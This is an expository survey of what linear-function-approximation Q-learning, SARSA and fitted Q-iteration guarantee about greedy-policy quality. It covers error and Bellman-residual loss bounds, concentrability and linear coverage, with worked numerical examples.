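# What Value-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Guarantees About the Learned Policy

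## Q-functions, linear features and the question of policy quality

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions guided only by a numerical reward. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state, then take the action with the highest estimate. The function that gives these estimates is called the Q-function. The best-known value-based method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which reached human-level play on a variety of Atari video games, is Q-learning with a neural network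 as the Q-function.

In a small problem, the Q-function can be a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Larger problems can have far too many states for a table. Jamieson, in the University of Washington lecture *Linear Function Approximation*, puts the number of possible Atari frames at around 10^60,000. The Q-function estimate then has to generalise from the states in the data to other states, and the simplest way to do this is to make it a weighted sum of fixed features, which is called linear function approximation. It is far easier to analyse than a neural network, but the theory of what policy it produces is still incomplete.

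### Markov decision processes and the Bellman operator

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the "effective horizon" because the number of steps a reward takes to lose half its value is proportional to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 1/(1−γ). Much of the literature drops the discount and ends every episode after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. H then takes the place of 1/(1−γ), and each step has its own Q-function.

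The value V^π(s) of a policy π is its expected total discounted reward starting from state s. Its Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward of taking action a in s and following π afterwards. The optimal Q-function Q*(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal in every state. Given Q*, we can find such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities by choosing an action with the largest Q*(s,a) in each state.

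Any Q-function, accurate or not, has a greedy policy, which chooses an action with the highest Q-value in each state. The policy loss is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the learned policy, and it is the quantity that matters to someone who intends to use the policy.

Nearly all value-based algorithms rest on the Bellman operator T, which replaces a Q-function by the immediate reward plus the discounted best next value:

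(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a' of Q(s',a') ]

where the average E runs over the random next state s'. Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged. T also pulls any two Q-functions together. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most D at every state and action. In any next state their maxima over actions then differ by at most D too, and averaging over next states cannot widen the difference. The rewards cancel, and the discount shrinks what remains, so TQ₁ and TQ₂ differ by at most γD. In technical terms, T is a contraction in the maximum norm, the norm that measures the largest single difference.

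Applying T repeatedly, which is called value iteration, therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting estimate of zero, the error is at most 10 at first and at most 0.1 after 44 rounds, however many states there are.

### Linear Q-functions

A linear Q-function has the form Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ, where φ(s,a) is a vector of d features fixed in advance and θ is a vector of d weights that the algorithm learns. The features can be polynomials of the state, sinusoids of various frequencies, or the outputs of a neural network that has finished training.

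A lookup table is the special case of linear function approximation in which every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, so each weight is one entry of the table. State aggregation partitions the states into groups and keeps one weight per group (or, for a Q-function, one per group and action). Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) describe it as the simplest kind of value-function approximation. For example, a thermostat that rounds the temperature to the nearest degree aggregates states. Since all states in a group share the same estimates, the greedy policy takes the same action in all of them.

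When there are fewer weights than state-action pairs, Q* may not be linear in the features. Realizability is the assumption that it is. Even when Q* is linear, applying the Bellman operator T to another linear Q-function usually gives a function that is not linear. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance, over all linear Q-functions Q, from TQ to the nearest linear Q-function.

Multiplying θ by a positive number scales all estimates by the same factor, so their order and the greedy policy don't change. The weight space therefore splits into greedy regions, which are wedges extending from the origin, one for each greedy policy that the features can express.

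### Q-learning, SARSA and fitted Q-iteration

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s'. Linear Q-learning, in the form that Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analysed, computes an error δ and nudges the weights along the features of the pair it has just visited:

δ = r + γ · max over b of φ(s',b)·θ − φ(s,a)·θ

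θ ← θ + α δ φ(s,a)

The step size α is a small positive number, and the first two terms of δ form the target. If the target were constant, the update would be ordinary gradient descent on a squared error. But the target contains θ, so it changes with the weights, and the standard convergence arguments for gradient descent don't apply.

SARSA, which Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced in 1994, replaces the maximum by the estimate for the action a' that the agent really takes next:

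δ = r + γ φ(s',a')·θ − φ(s,a)·θ

Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* points out that the Q-learning and SARSA update rules differ only when the agent explores, meaning it takes a non-greedy action. The consequences can still be large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a route along a cliff edge. Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy, so it learns the shortest path, right at the edge, even though the agent occasionally falls off while exploring. SARSA evaluates the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory actions, so it learns a safer path further inland.

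Fitted Q-iteration, or approximate value iteration, works through a batch of recorded transitions in rounds. In each round, it uses the current weights θ to compute a target y = r + γ · max over b of φ(s',b)·θ for every transition, then chooses new weights that minimise the sum of (φ(s,a)·θ − y)² over the batch. The finite-horizon version that Jamieson presents starts at the last step, where there are no later rewards to estimate, runs one regression per step back to the first, and returns the greedy policy.

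This is value iteration with a least-squares fit after every application of T, and the fit breaks the contraction argument. Least squares never increases root-mean-square distances over the data, whereas T shrinks the largest single difference. Because these facts concern different norms, they do not combine into a contraction, and the estimates can diverge. State aggregation avoids this problem as long as the data stay the same, because fitting one weight to a group averages the targets in that group, and averaging cannot increase the largest difference. In general, a linear Q-function that is unchanged by a backup followed by a fit solves the projected Bellman equation, which Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, note that linear Q-learning is also meant to solve.

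Three pieces of practical machinery recur throughout the literature.

The behaviour policy is the rule that selects the actions in the data. It can be the policy under evaluation, as in SARSA, or an unrelated one, such as a human operator's past decisions.

An ε-greedy policy takes the greedy action with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. This keeps every action in the data, but it also makes the policy change abruptly whenever a different action's estimated value becomes the highest, even by a tiny margin.

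A target network is an older copy of the weights that the algorithm uses to compute the target and refreshes only occasionally. Because the target stays fixed between refreshes, Q-learning with infrequent refreshes behaves much like fitted Q-iteration.

### Convergence, accuracy and policy quality

With a lookup table, Q-learning converges to Q* with probability one if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum is infinite, the sum of their squares finite). SARSA with a constant ε converges to the Q-function of the ε-greedy policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains. It converges to Q* if ε instead falls to zero slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every state-action pair. Convergence to Q* is enough to make the greedy policy exactly optimal, because once the largest error is smaller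 than half the smallest gap in Q* between a best action and an inferior one, every inferior action has a lower estimated value than the best action. The remaining open question for tables is speed. Chen and colleagues report that standard variants of Q-learning need more data than the theoretical minimum in some regimes.

With fewer features than table entries, whether the weights converge, whether the Q-function is accurate and whether the greedy policy is good become three separate questions. A problem with a single state is enough to show this. Suppose action A has reward 1, action B has reward 0.9, both lead back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. Then Q*(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and Q*(B) = 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9. The difference of 0.1 is the action gap. An agent that always takes B earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its policy loss is 1.

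Estimates of 100 for A and −100 for B have errors of 90 and 109.9, yet the greedy policy picks A and has no loss. Estimates of 9.94 for A and 9.96 for B are each within 0.06 of the truth, but the greedy policy picks B. Its loss is many times the estimation error because the agent repeats the mistake at every step, giving up 0.1 each time over an effective horizon of 10.

Convergence is just as weakly related to the quality of the policy. Suppose there is only one weight θ, with feature 2 for action A and feature 1 for action B, so that the estimates are 2θ and θ. Any positive θ makes A the greedy action. Suppose also that a behaviour policy picks A and B equally often while linear Q-learning runs. While θ is positive, the update is α(2 − 0.4θ) after A and α(0.9 + 0.8θ) after B, which averages α(1.45 + 0.2θ). Q-learning therefore diverges and the error in its Q-function grows without limit,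 but the greedy policy is optimal throughout.

With features of 1 for A and 1.01 for B instead, the average update for positive θ is roughly α(0.9545 − 0.0965θ). If the step sizes shrink suitably, the weight converges from any starting point to θ ≈ 9.89, where this update is zero. The estimates for A and B are then 9.89 and 9.99, both within about one per cent of Q*, but the greedy policy always takes B, which is the worst possible policy in this problem.

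The features here are contrived so that no positive weight can rank the two actions correctly, but both halves of the example have counterparts in the literature. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from many practitioners' experience that agents often perform close to optimally while their estimated values are still far off. Conversely, Lim and Lee construct a case in which their condition guarantees that linear Q-learning converges, but the solution still yields a sub-optimal policy.

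### Sutton's question

In 1999 Richard Sutton listed four open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning. One concerned SARSA with linear features and ε-greedy exploration. There may be no weights at which this algorithm's average update is zero, yet the weights stay bounded and seem to "chatter" near a good policy. Sutton thought this behaviour might be perfectly satisfactory in practice, and asked, "What can be assured about the quality of the chattering solution?" (quoted in Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022, *Does DQN Learn?*).

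The greedy regions explain why the weights chatter. As long as θ stays inside one region, the ε-greedy policy is constant, so SARSA evaluates a fixed policy and moves the weights towards that policy's solution. That solution may lie in a different region. When the weights cross the boundary, the policy changes, and the new policy's solution may lie back in the region they just left.

In 2000, Gordon used this picture to give a partial answer for a version of SARSA that changes its policy only between episodes. There are finitely many ε-greedy policies, so some ball contains all the points to which the weights would converge under each fixed policy. When the weights are far outside this ball, each update moves them towards it on average, so with probability one they end up in a bounded region. Gordon acknowledged that the bound was too loose to suggest that the resulting Q-function is useful.

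A bound on the size of the weights, however tight, does not by itself rule out any policy. The weights that give the same greedy policy form a wedge with its tip at the origin, so any ball around the origin contains weights for every greedy policy that the features can express, including the worst. Twenty years after Gordon's theorem, Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, still described the quality of the policies in the region of oscillation as not well understood.

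Later results each cover part of the linear case. Some bound the policy loss that results from a known error in the estimate. Others guarantee a good policy under assumptions about the features, or prove that a given assumption is too weak for any algorithm to succeed efficiently. Convergence theorems are mostly about the weights. Where no theorem applies, the evidence comes from experiments and from small problems that researchers have solved exactly.

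## What a known error bound says about the greedy policy

In the one-state problem with actions A and B, estimates within 0.06 of Q* produced a greedy policy that lost 1, which is close to the largest loss that an error of 0.06 can cause there. In any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the largest error in a Q-function limits the loss of its greedy policy, however the Q-function was produced.

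### From the error in Q to the loss of the policy

Suppose a Q-function Q is within ε of Q* at every state and action, and let π be its greedy policy. In some state s, let a be an optimal action and b the action that π takes. Since π is greedy, Q(s,b) is at least Q(s,a). But Q can overrate b by at most ε and underrate a by at most ε, so

Q*(s,b) ≥ Q(s,b) − ε ≥ Q(s,a) − ε ≥ Q*(s,a) − 2ε

Q*(s,b) is the value of taking b once and acting optimally ever after. Following π for a single step therefore costs at most 2ε.

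The agent follows π at every step, so these costs add up. Let L(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s) be the policy loss from state s, where V* is the value of the optimal policy. The loss consists of the cost of taking b now plus the discounted loss from the next state onwards:

L(s) = [V*(s) − Q*(s,b)] + γ · E[L(s')] ≤ 2ε + γ · E[L(s')]

Applying the same inequality to L(s') and to the loss at each later state gives 2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + …, which sums to 2ε/(1−γ).

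Dimitri Bertsekas had a bound of this kind for state values in a 1987 textbook. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) brought it to the machine learning community, tightened it by a factor of γ and extended it to Q-functions. The state-value version assumes an estimate of V* that is within ε in every state. The agent picks the action that maximises the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, which requires knowing the rewards and the transition probabilities. This one-step look-ahead is itself a Q-function. Its rewards are exact and the discount shrinks the error in the next state's value, so it is within γε of Q*, and the loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ). If the rewards are also wrong by up to α, the look-ahead is within γε + α of Q*, and the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ).

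A problem with two states attains the bound of 2γε/(1−γ), although the online notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* call it quite likely loose, and it may well be for typical problems. Let γ = 0.9. In state 1 the agent can stay for a reward of 0.91 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1, and state 2 gives a reward of 1 forever, so both states have optimal value 10. Estimates of 10.05 for state 1 and 9.95 for state 2 have ε = 0.05. The look-ahead values are then equal, with 0.91 + 0.9 × 10.05 = 9.955 for staying and 1 + 0.9 × 9.95 = 9.955 for moving. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it stays forever and loses 0.09 per step, for a total discounted loss of 0.9, which equals 2γε/(1−γ).

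### A bound that does not need Q*

Computing ε requires Q*, which is usually unknown. The Bellman residual does not require Q*, because it compares Q with its own backup TQ. Below, δ denotes the largest absolute difference between Q and TQ over all states and actions.

Since T leaves Q* unchanged and shrinks differences by a factor of γ, the distance D between Q and Q* satisfies D ≤ δ + γD, so D ≤ δ/(1−γ). Substituting δ/(1−γ) for ε bounds the loss by 2δ/(1−γ)². Singh and Yee suggested this substitution for their own bounds. It is valid, but the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears twice in the resulting bound.

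A more direct argument counts it once. Because π is greedy, the maximum inside TQ is always the estimate for the action that π would take, so TQ is also the backup of Q under the fixed policy π. That backup is a contraction too, and the Q-function it leaves unchanged is Q^π, the true Q-function of π. By the same reasoning as before, Q is within δ/(1−γ) of Q^π as well as of Q*. In any state s, with b again the greedy action,

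V*(s) ≤ Q(s,b) + δ/(1−γ) ≤ V^π(s) + 2δ/(1−γ)

The left inequality holds because Q(s,b) is the largest estimate in state s, and no action's optimal value in s can exceed it by more than the error in Q. The loss is therefore at most 2δ/(1−γ).

The chained argument ignores that much of the error in Q can be harmless. Suppose both estimates are 9.5 in the one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0.9 and γ = 0.9. The backups are 1 + 8.55 = 9.55 for A and 0.9 + 8.55 = 9.45 for B, so δ = 0.05. The true values are 10 and 9.9, so the error is as large as 0.5. A and B share most of that error, and a shared error doesn't change which action looks better. The chained bound counts all of it as if it could change the ranking, so it allows a loss of 10, the most the agent could earn, while the direct bound allows a loss of 1.

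In *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, Petrik and Zilberstein (2011) attribute the residual bound to Williams and Baird's *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994). "Tight" means that no smaller constant would be correct for every problem. The example just given confirms this for Q-functions, because when both estimates are 9.5, a greedy policy may choose B every time and lose exactly 1. The same problem attains the bound in terms of ε when both estimates are 9.95, since ε is then 0.05 and always choosing B again loses 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1. In either case, raising the estimate for B slightly makes B the only greedy choice. Any improvement on these bounds therefore has to use information beyond a single worst-case error, such as the action gap or how often the agent makes the mistake.

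### Finite horizons

With a horizon of H steps and no discounting, the chained bound becomes 2H²ε′, where ε′ is the Bellman error at each stage, the largest difference between one stage's estimate and the backup of the next stage's estimate. These errors add up, so the estimate differs from Q* by at most Hε′, and each of the H greedy choices loses at most 2Hε′ in value. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the bound to analyse a version of fitted Q-iteration.

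Here ε′ bounds the Bellman error at each stage, while ε bounds the distance from Q* at each stage. With the bound on distance from Q*, the loss is at most 2Hε. The direct argument improves the Bellman-error bound to 2Hε′, because the first-stage estimate is within Hε′ of both the optimal value and the greedy policy's value. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, and a maximum possible return of 10, the chained bound is 2 and the direct bound is 0.2. This difference can greatly affect the required sample size. In the regression theorem of Eaton and colleagues, the required number of samples grows as 1/ε′⁶, so making ε′ ten times smaller requires a million times more data.

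### What the numbers look like

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is 1/(1−γ), so the bound 2ε/(1−γ) is 2ε times that loss for every γ.

| Rewards between 0 and 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 10 | 100 |
| Bound for an error ε = 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
| Bound for a residual δ = 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
| Chained bound for δ = 0.05 | 10 | 1,000 |
| ε = 0.5 as a share of the largest possible Q-value | 5% | 0.5% |

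Once ε reaches 1/2, the bound guarantees nothing about the greedy policy, and accurate estimates can in fact lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose a single state has two actions, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and γ = 0.99. Then Q* is 100 for A and 99 for B. If both estimates are 99.5, each is off by only about half a per cent, yet the greedy policy can break the tie by always taking B and receive no reward.

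A residual of 1/2 is equally uninformative, and achieving it takes no learning. If every estimate is the constant 1/(2(1−γ)), the backup at a pair with reward r differs from the estimate by r − 1/2, which is at most 1/2 in size. This Q-function has no preference between any two actions. A learned Q-function therefore needs a residual well below 1/2 at every state and action before the certificate is informative.

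Singh and Yee also warned that a small loss does not necessarily mean the agent succeeds. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and γ = 0.8. From a state 20 steps away, the optimal value is 0.8^20, or about 0.012. An agent could therefore never reach the goal from that state and still meet a guarantee that the loss is at most 0.02 everywhere.

### Certificates, and why they are rarely available

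Both bounds hold for any features, data and algorithm, whether or not the algorithm converged. For example, someone could stop a diverging run of Q-learning, compute δ for the current weights, and have a valid guarantee for the greedy policy those weights define.

These bounds can show that a greedy policy is good, but not that it is bad. In the one-state problem, the estimates of 100 for A and −100 for B give a useless bound even though their greedy policy is optimal. Rescaling can sometimes improve the residual bound. Multiplying a Q-function by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change its greedy policy, so the residual bound for any rescaled version also applies to that policy. In the example, multiplying by 0.0005 and adding 9.95 turns the estimates into 10 and 9.9, which have zero residual, so the policy is optimal. In larger problems, a search may not find a good rescaling,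 but it takes little extra computation once one can compute residuals.

These bounds are hard to compute because the maximum runs over every state and action, including those that no data set contains. A problem the size of an Atari game has too many state-action pairs to check, and missing a single pair with a large error is enough to invalidate the guarantee.

The backup at each pair also averages over next states, which requires the transition probabilities. A single recorded transition gives a noisy estimate of this average. If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and γ = 0.9, the error that Q-learning computes from one transition is 4.5 or −4.5 even when Q equals Q*. Averaging many transitions from the same state and action reduces the noise, but this requires a simulator that can return to that state on demand.

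Petrik and Zilberstein derived a bound that extends a residual from sampled states to all states. It adds two terms to the residual, one for the unsampled states and one for the estimated transitions, then multiplies the total by 2/(1−γ). The term for unsampled states requires that rewards, features and transition probabilities change slowly between nearby states, at known maximum rates, and that every state lie close to a sampled one. These assumptions are plausible for a pendulum with two state variables, but in general the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. A regular grid needs 5^10 points, nearly ten million, to put every point of a ten-dimensional unit cube within 0.1 of a sample in each coordinate, and the resulting error still depends on the smoothness constants.

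### Choosing the weights to minimise the certificate

Since a small maximum residual guarantees a good policy, an algorithm could choose θ to minimise that residual. Suppose some linear Q-function is within ε of Q* everywhere. Its backup is within γε of Q*, so its residual is at most (1+γ)ε, and the minimiser's residual can be no larger. The greedy policy of the minimiser then loses at most 2(1+γ)ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.38 out of a possible 10. The argument assumes only that Q* is nearly linear, and does not need coverage or closure of the features under T.

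However, Petrik and Zilberstein proved that deciding whether any linear state-value function has a maximum residual below a given threshold is NP-complete, even when the decision process is fully known. Their proof encodes a logical formula made of clauses, each of which is an "or" of three terms, where a term is a variable or its negation. Each clause becomes a state with three actions, each leading to a state for one of its terms. Each variable gets one weight, with feature +1 in the states for the variable and −1 in the states for its negation, so the sign of the weight acts as a truth value. An extra state keeps the values of the clause states high. A clause state can then have a small residual only if one of its actions leads to a true term, whose value is high, so finding weights that give a small maximum residual amounts to satisfying the formula.

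The problem is hard because of the maximum over actions. For a fixed policy, minimising the largest residual is a linear program, which is easy to solve. Petrik and Zilberstein therefore wrote the full problem as a bilinear program, whose objective multiplies policy variables by residual variables. They restrict the search to value functions that are nowhere below their own backup. This does not weaken the guarantee as long as the features include a constant, because adding a large enough constant to any value function makes it satisfy the restriction without changing its greedy policy. The smallest achievable value of the largest residual doubles under the restriction, but the loss bound for a given residual is half as large.

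If either the policy or the value function is fixed, the bilinear program becomes a linear program in the other. Alternating between the two linear programs is a form of approximate policy iteration that stops after finitely many rounds and never increases the residual, but it can stop short of the global minimum. Integer programming solvers can search for the exact global minimum, though their running time may grow exponentially. On an inverted pendulum with 100 features, most solutions found by a solver given 60 seconds were within about 10 per cent of optimal.

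The experiments show that the bound can be far from the actual policy loss. On a chain of 200 states, with 15 randomly chosen features and 50 runs, the bilinear programs attained the smallest maximum residuals most reliably, but approximate policy iteration with a least-squares fit and a method based on linear programming could achieve lower policy loss despite much larger residuals. On the mountain car problem, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the alternating algorithm reached an average residual of 0.13 with 144 features, against 3.6 or more for linear programming and for least-squares policy iteration. Because γ was 0.99, even a residual of 0.13 guarantees only that the loss is below 26. The reward for reaching the top is 1, so if the episode ends there, no policy can lose more than 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. On the pendulum problem, the bilinear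 method had significantly lower loss than a regularised linear program when given enough samples, but this result came from running the policies, not from the bound.

### Minimising the squared residual instead

Gradient methods work better with a smoother objective than a maximum. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, analysed f(θ), half the sum of squared residuals over all states and actions, for linear Q-functions. No single residual can exceed the square root of 2f(θ) in magnitude, so a small f(θ) still guarantees that the greedy policy is near-optimal at any θ.

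Within each greedy region, f is quadratic. The quadratics join continuously at the region boundaries, where f has kinks, and f is not convex overall. Lee and Yang proved that a generalised form of gradient descent, with a step-size rule that guarantees progress, has limit points and that all of them are stationary. Fitted Q-iteration lacks this guarantee. Q* is the only stationary point with a lookup table, but there may be several with fewer features, and Lee and Yang note that relating the resulting policies to the optimal one is generally difficult.

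This defect appears even in a problem with one state and one weight. Let actions A and B have rewards −1 and −1.1 and features 1 and −1, and let γ = 0.9. For positive θ the residuals are −1 − 0.1θ and −1.1 + 1.9θ, and f has a local minimum at θ ≈ 0.55, where the greedy policy takes A. For negative θ, f has another local minimum at θ ≈ −0.49, where the greedy policy takes B. Gradient descent with small steps from a negative weight converges to this second minimum, whose policy loses 0.1 at every step, or 1 in total after discounting. The value of f is lower at the first minimum (0.56 against 0.66), so here the global minimiser gives the optimal policy. But the certificate doesn't distinguish the two, because both have a residual above 1 in absolute value. At either minimum it allows a loss of more than 20, although the worst policy in this problem loses only 1.

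Lee and Yang show that the distance from the global minimiser of f to Q* is at most the error of the best least-squares fit to Q*, multiplied by (1+γ)/(1−γ) and by the square root of the number of state-action pairs, which is 1,000 for a million pairs. The bound is therefore useful mainly when Q* is almost exactly linear. In that case, they also show that f is strongly convex near Q* and has a single local minimiser there, but this doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will start close enough to reach it.

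They also studied a version that replaces the maximum in T with a smooth approximation that has a temperature λ. This removes the kinks, so ordinary gradient descent with a suitable constant step size drives the gradient to zero. With a lookup table, gradient descent converges exponentially fast to the fixed point of the smoothed operator, which differs from Q*. The smooth maximum over k actions exceeds the true one by at most λ ln k, so the residual of that fixed point under T is at most γλ ln k. For four actions, λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is about 0.0125, and by the residual bound the greedy policy loses at most 0.25 out of a possible 10. With linear features, the smoothed objective is still not convex, and gradient descent may again stop at a poor stationary point.

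When there are too many states to visit, a sum over all pairs is also no easier to compute than a maximum, so practical methods average the squared residual over data. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016, *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*) compared minimising the average residual with maximising the policy's value directly. They found that a low average residual can be a poor guide to the policy's value unless the data match the states and actions that an optimal policy visits.

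## What the average Bellman error on data can show

Learning algorithms rarely minimise the largest residual. Least-squares regression minimises the average squared error over the state-action pairs in the data, and statistical theory bounds its average error on new pairs from the same distribution. This average can be small even when the error at a few pairs is large.

The average error always implies some bound on the largest error. If N state-action pairs are equally common in the data, the largest error is at most √N times the root-mean-square error. With a million pairs, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 therefore allows an error of 10 on one of them. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, called this bound very loose for large problems and replaced the number of states with a measure of how well the data match the states that policies visit.

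### Concentrability

The agent's starting state is drawn from a fixed distribution. For a policy π, let d^π(s,a) be the share of discounted time that the agent spends at the state-action pair (s,a) when it follows π, so that d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Pr^π(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Now let π be the greedy policy of some Q-function Q. At the start, Q's estimate for π's action differs from π's true value by the discounted sum of the residuals Q − TQ along π's path. The optimal value exceeds the same estimate by at most the discounted sum of |Q − TQ| along the optimal policy's path. Adding the two gives

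loss ≤ [ average of |Q − TQ| over d^π* + average of |Q − TQ| over d^π ] / (1−γ)

where π* is an optimal policy. These averages run over the pairs that the two policies visit, whereas the data have their own distribution μ. The concentrability coefficient C is the largest ratio d(s,a)/μ(s,a) over all pairs, here taken over both policies. The average of a squared residual over d is at most C times its average over μ, so

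loss ≤ 2√C · ε / (1−γ)

where ε is the root-mean-square residual over μ. With γ = 0.9, C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4. Compared with the maximum-norm bound, the average residual replaces the largest one, at the price of a factor √C.

C is infinite if the data are missing even one state-action pair that either policy visits. If a pair is only nearly missing, the average Bellman error can be small even though the Q-function is badly wrong, as a small example shows. Let γ = 0.9, and let the agent start in a state with two actions, left and right, that both give reward 0. Going left leads to a state that gives reward 0.5 at every step forever, and going right leads to a state that gives reward 0 forever. The value of going left is therefore 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the value of going right is 0. Take a Q-function that is correct for going left and for the left state, but assigns 10 to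 the right state and 9 to going right. Its only non-zero residual is at the right state, where it is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

Suppose one transition in 10,000 comes from the worthless state and the other three pairs share the rest equally. The root-mean-square residual is then 0.01. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 transitions contain none from the worthless state, and their measured residual is exactly zero. The greedy policy still goes right and loses the full 4.5. It spends 90 per cent of its discounted time in the worthless state, so C = 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000. The bound is about 19, which is correct but useless, because rewards between 0 and 1 limit any loss to 10.

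### Munos's bounds for value and policy iteration

Munos applied the same idea to approximate value iteration, which includes fitted Q-iteration. If the fit in every round has a root-mean-square error of at most ε over the data, then after many rounds

loss ≤ 2γ√C · ε / (1−γ)²

Bounding the coefficient C is a stronger condition here. Let c(m) be the largest ratio, over all states and all sequences of m policies, between the probability of reaching a state after m steps and the frequency of that state in the data. C is the weighted average of the c(m), with weights (1−γ)² m γ^(m−1). The sequence may switch policies at every step because the greedy policy can change from round to round, and an early error affects the final policy through all the policies in between.

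Approximate policy iteration alternates between estimating the current policy's Q-function and switching to the greedy policy for that estimate. Its bound has the same form, but ε is the residual of each estimate under the policy being evaluated. With γ = 0.9, C = 4 and ε = 0.01, both bounds allow a loss of up to 3.6, because both contain the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

C(ν,μ), which depends on where the agent starts, does not have to grow with the number of states. In a chain that Munos analysed, it can stay constant as the chain gets longer, while a cruder coefficient based on single transitions equals the number of states.

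Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, refined the bounds in two ways. They showed that the effect of errors in early rounds shrinks exponentially, so it is better to use more data in the later rounds. They also replaced the largest ratio with the average of the squared ratio over the data, which helps when the ratio is large only at pairs that the policy seldom visits. For example, if a policy spends 1 per cent of its time at a pair that makes up one millionth of the data, the largest ratio is 10,000 and contributes a factor of 100 to the bound. If the data match the policy elsewhere, the average squared ratio is only about 100, which reduces the factor to about 10.

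Their own example shows less of a gain. On a chain of 1,000 states with a policy that drifts to one end, the largest ratio approaches 1,000, while the root of the average squared ratio approaches √1000, or about 32. But a bound on the root-mean-square residual contains only the square root of the largest ratio, which is also about 32.

Coverage requirements also depend on the algorithm. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares variants of policy iteration by their concentrability constants. The mildest constant depends only on how well the data cover what the optimal policy visits. Conservative policy iteration, which mixes each new greedy policy into the old one in small steps, has a bound with this kind of constant.

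### Coverage for linear features

Linear functions can extrapolate, so the data need to cover directions in feature space and not every pair. The relevant object is the covariance matrix of the features in the data, Σ = E[φφᵀ], a d × d matrix. If two linear Q-functions differ by the weights w, their mean squared difference over the data is wᵀΣw. For any feature vector x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

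|x·w| ≤ √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) · √(wᵀΣw)

xᵀΣ⁻¹x limits how much larger the error at x can be than the average error on the data. For a policy, the natural choice of x is the average feature vector over d^π.

Suppose half the data have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). A policy that spends all its time at a state-action pair that is not in the data, with features (0.5, 0.5), has an infinite concentrability coefficient, but its linear coverage is 0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1. If 99 per cent of the data have features (1, 0) and 1 per cent have (0, 1), its linear coverage is about 25.

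This inequality applies to linear errors. A Bellman residual is linear if the features are closed under the backup, but realizability alone does not ensure that. Amortila, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, asked which notion of coverage is right when only the target function is linear. Their problem is to estimate the value of one fixed policy π from another policy's data, assuming that Q^π is linear in the features. They analysed LSTDQ (least-squares temporal differences for Q-functions), which solves the equations Aθ = b with

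A = E[ φ(s,a) (φ(s,a) − γφ(s',a'))ᵀ ], b = E[ φ(s,a) r ]

where the averages run over the data and π chooses a'. The obvious measure of coverage is how close A is to being singular, but its size changes if someone multiplies all features by a constant, and it ignores where the agent starts. Amortila and colleagues replaced it with the feature-dynamics coverage

C_φ = (1−γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀

where φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start under π. For large samples of size n, the error in the estimated value of π is at most a constant times V_max/(1−γ) · √(C_φ log(1/p)/n), plus terms that shrink faster, with probability 1−p. V_max is the largest possible value.

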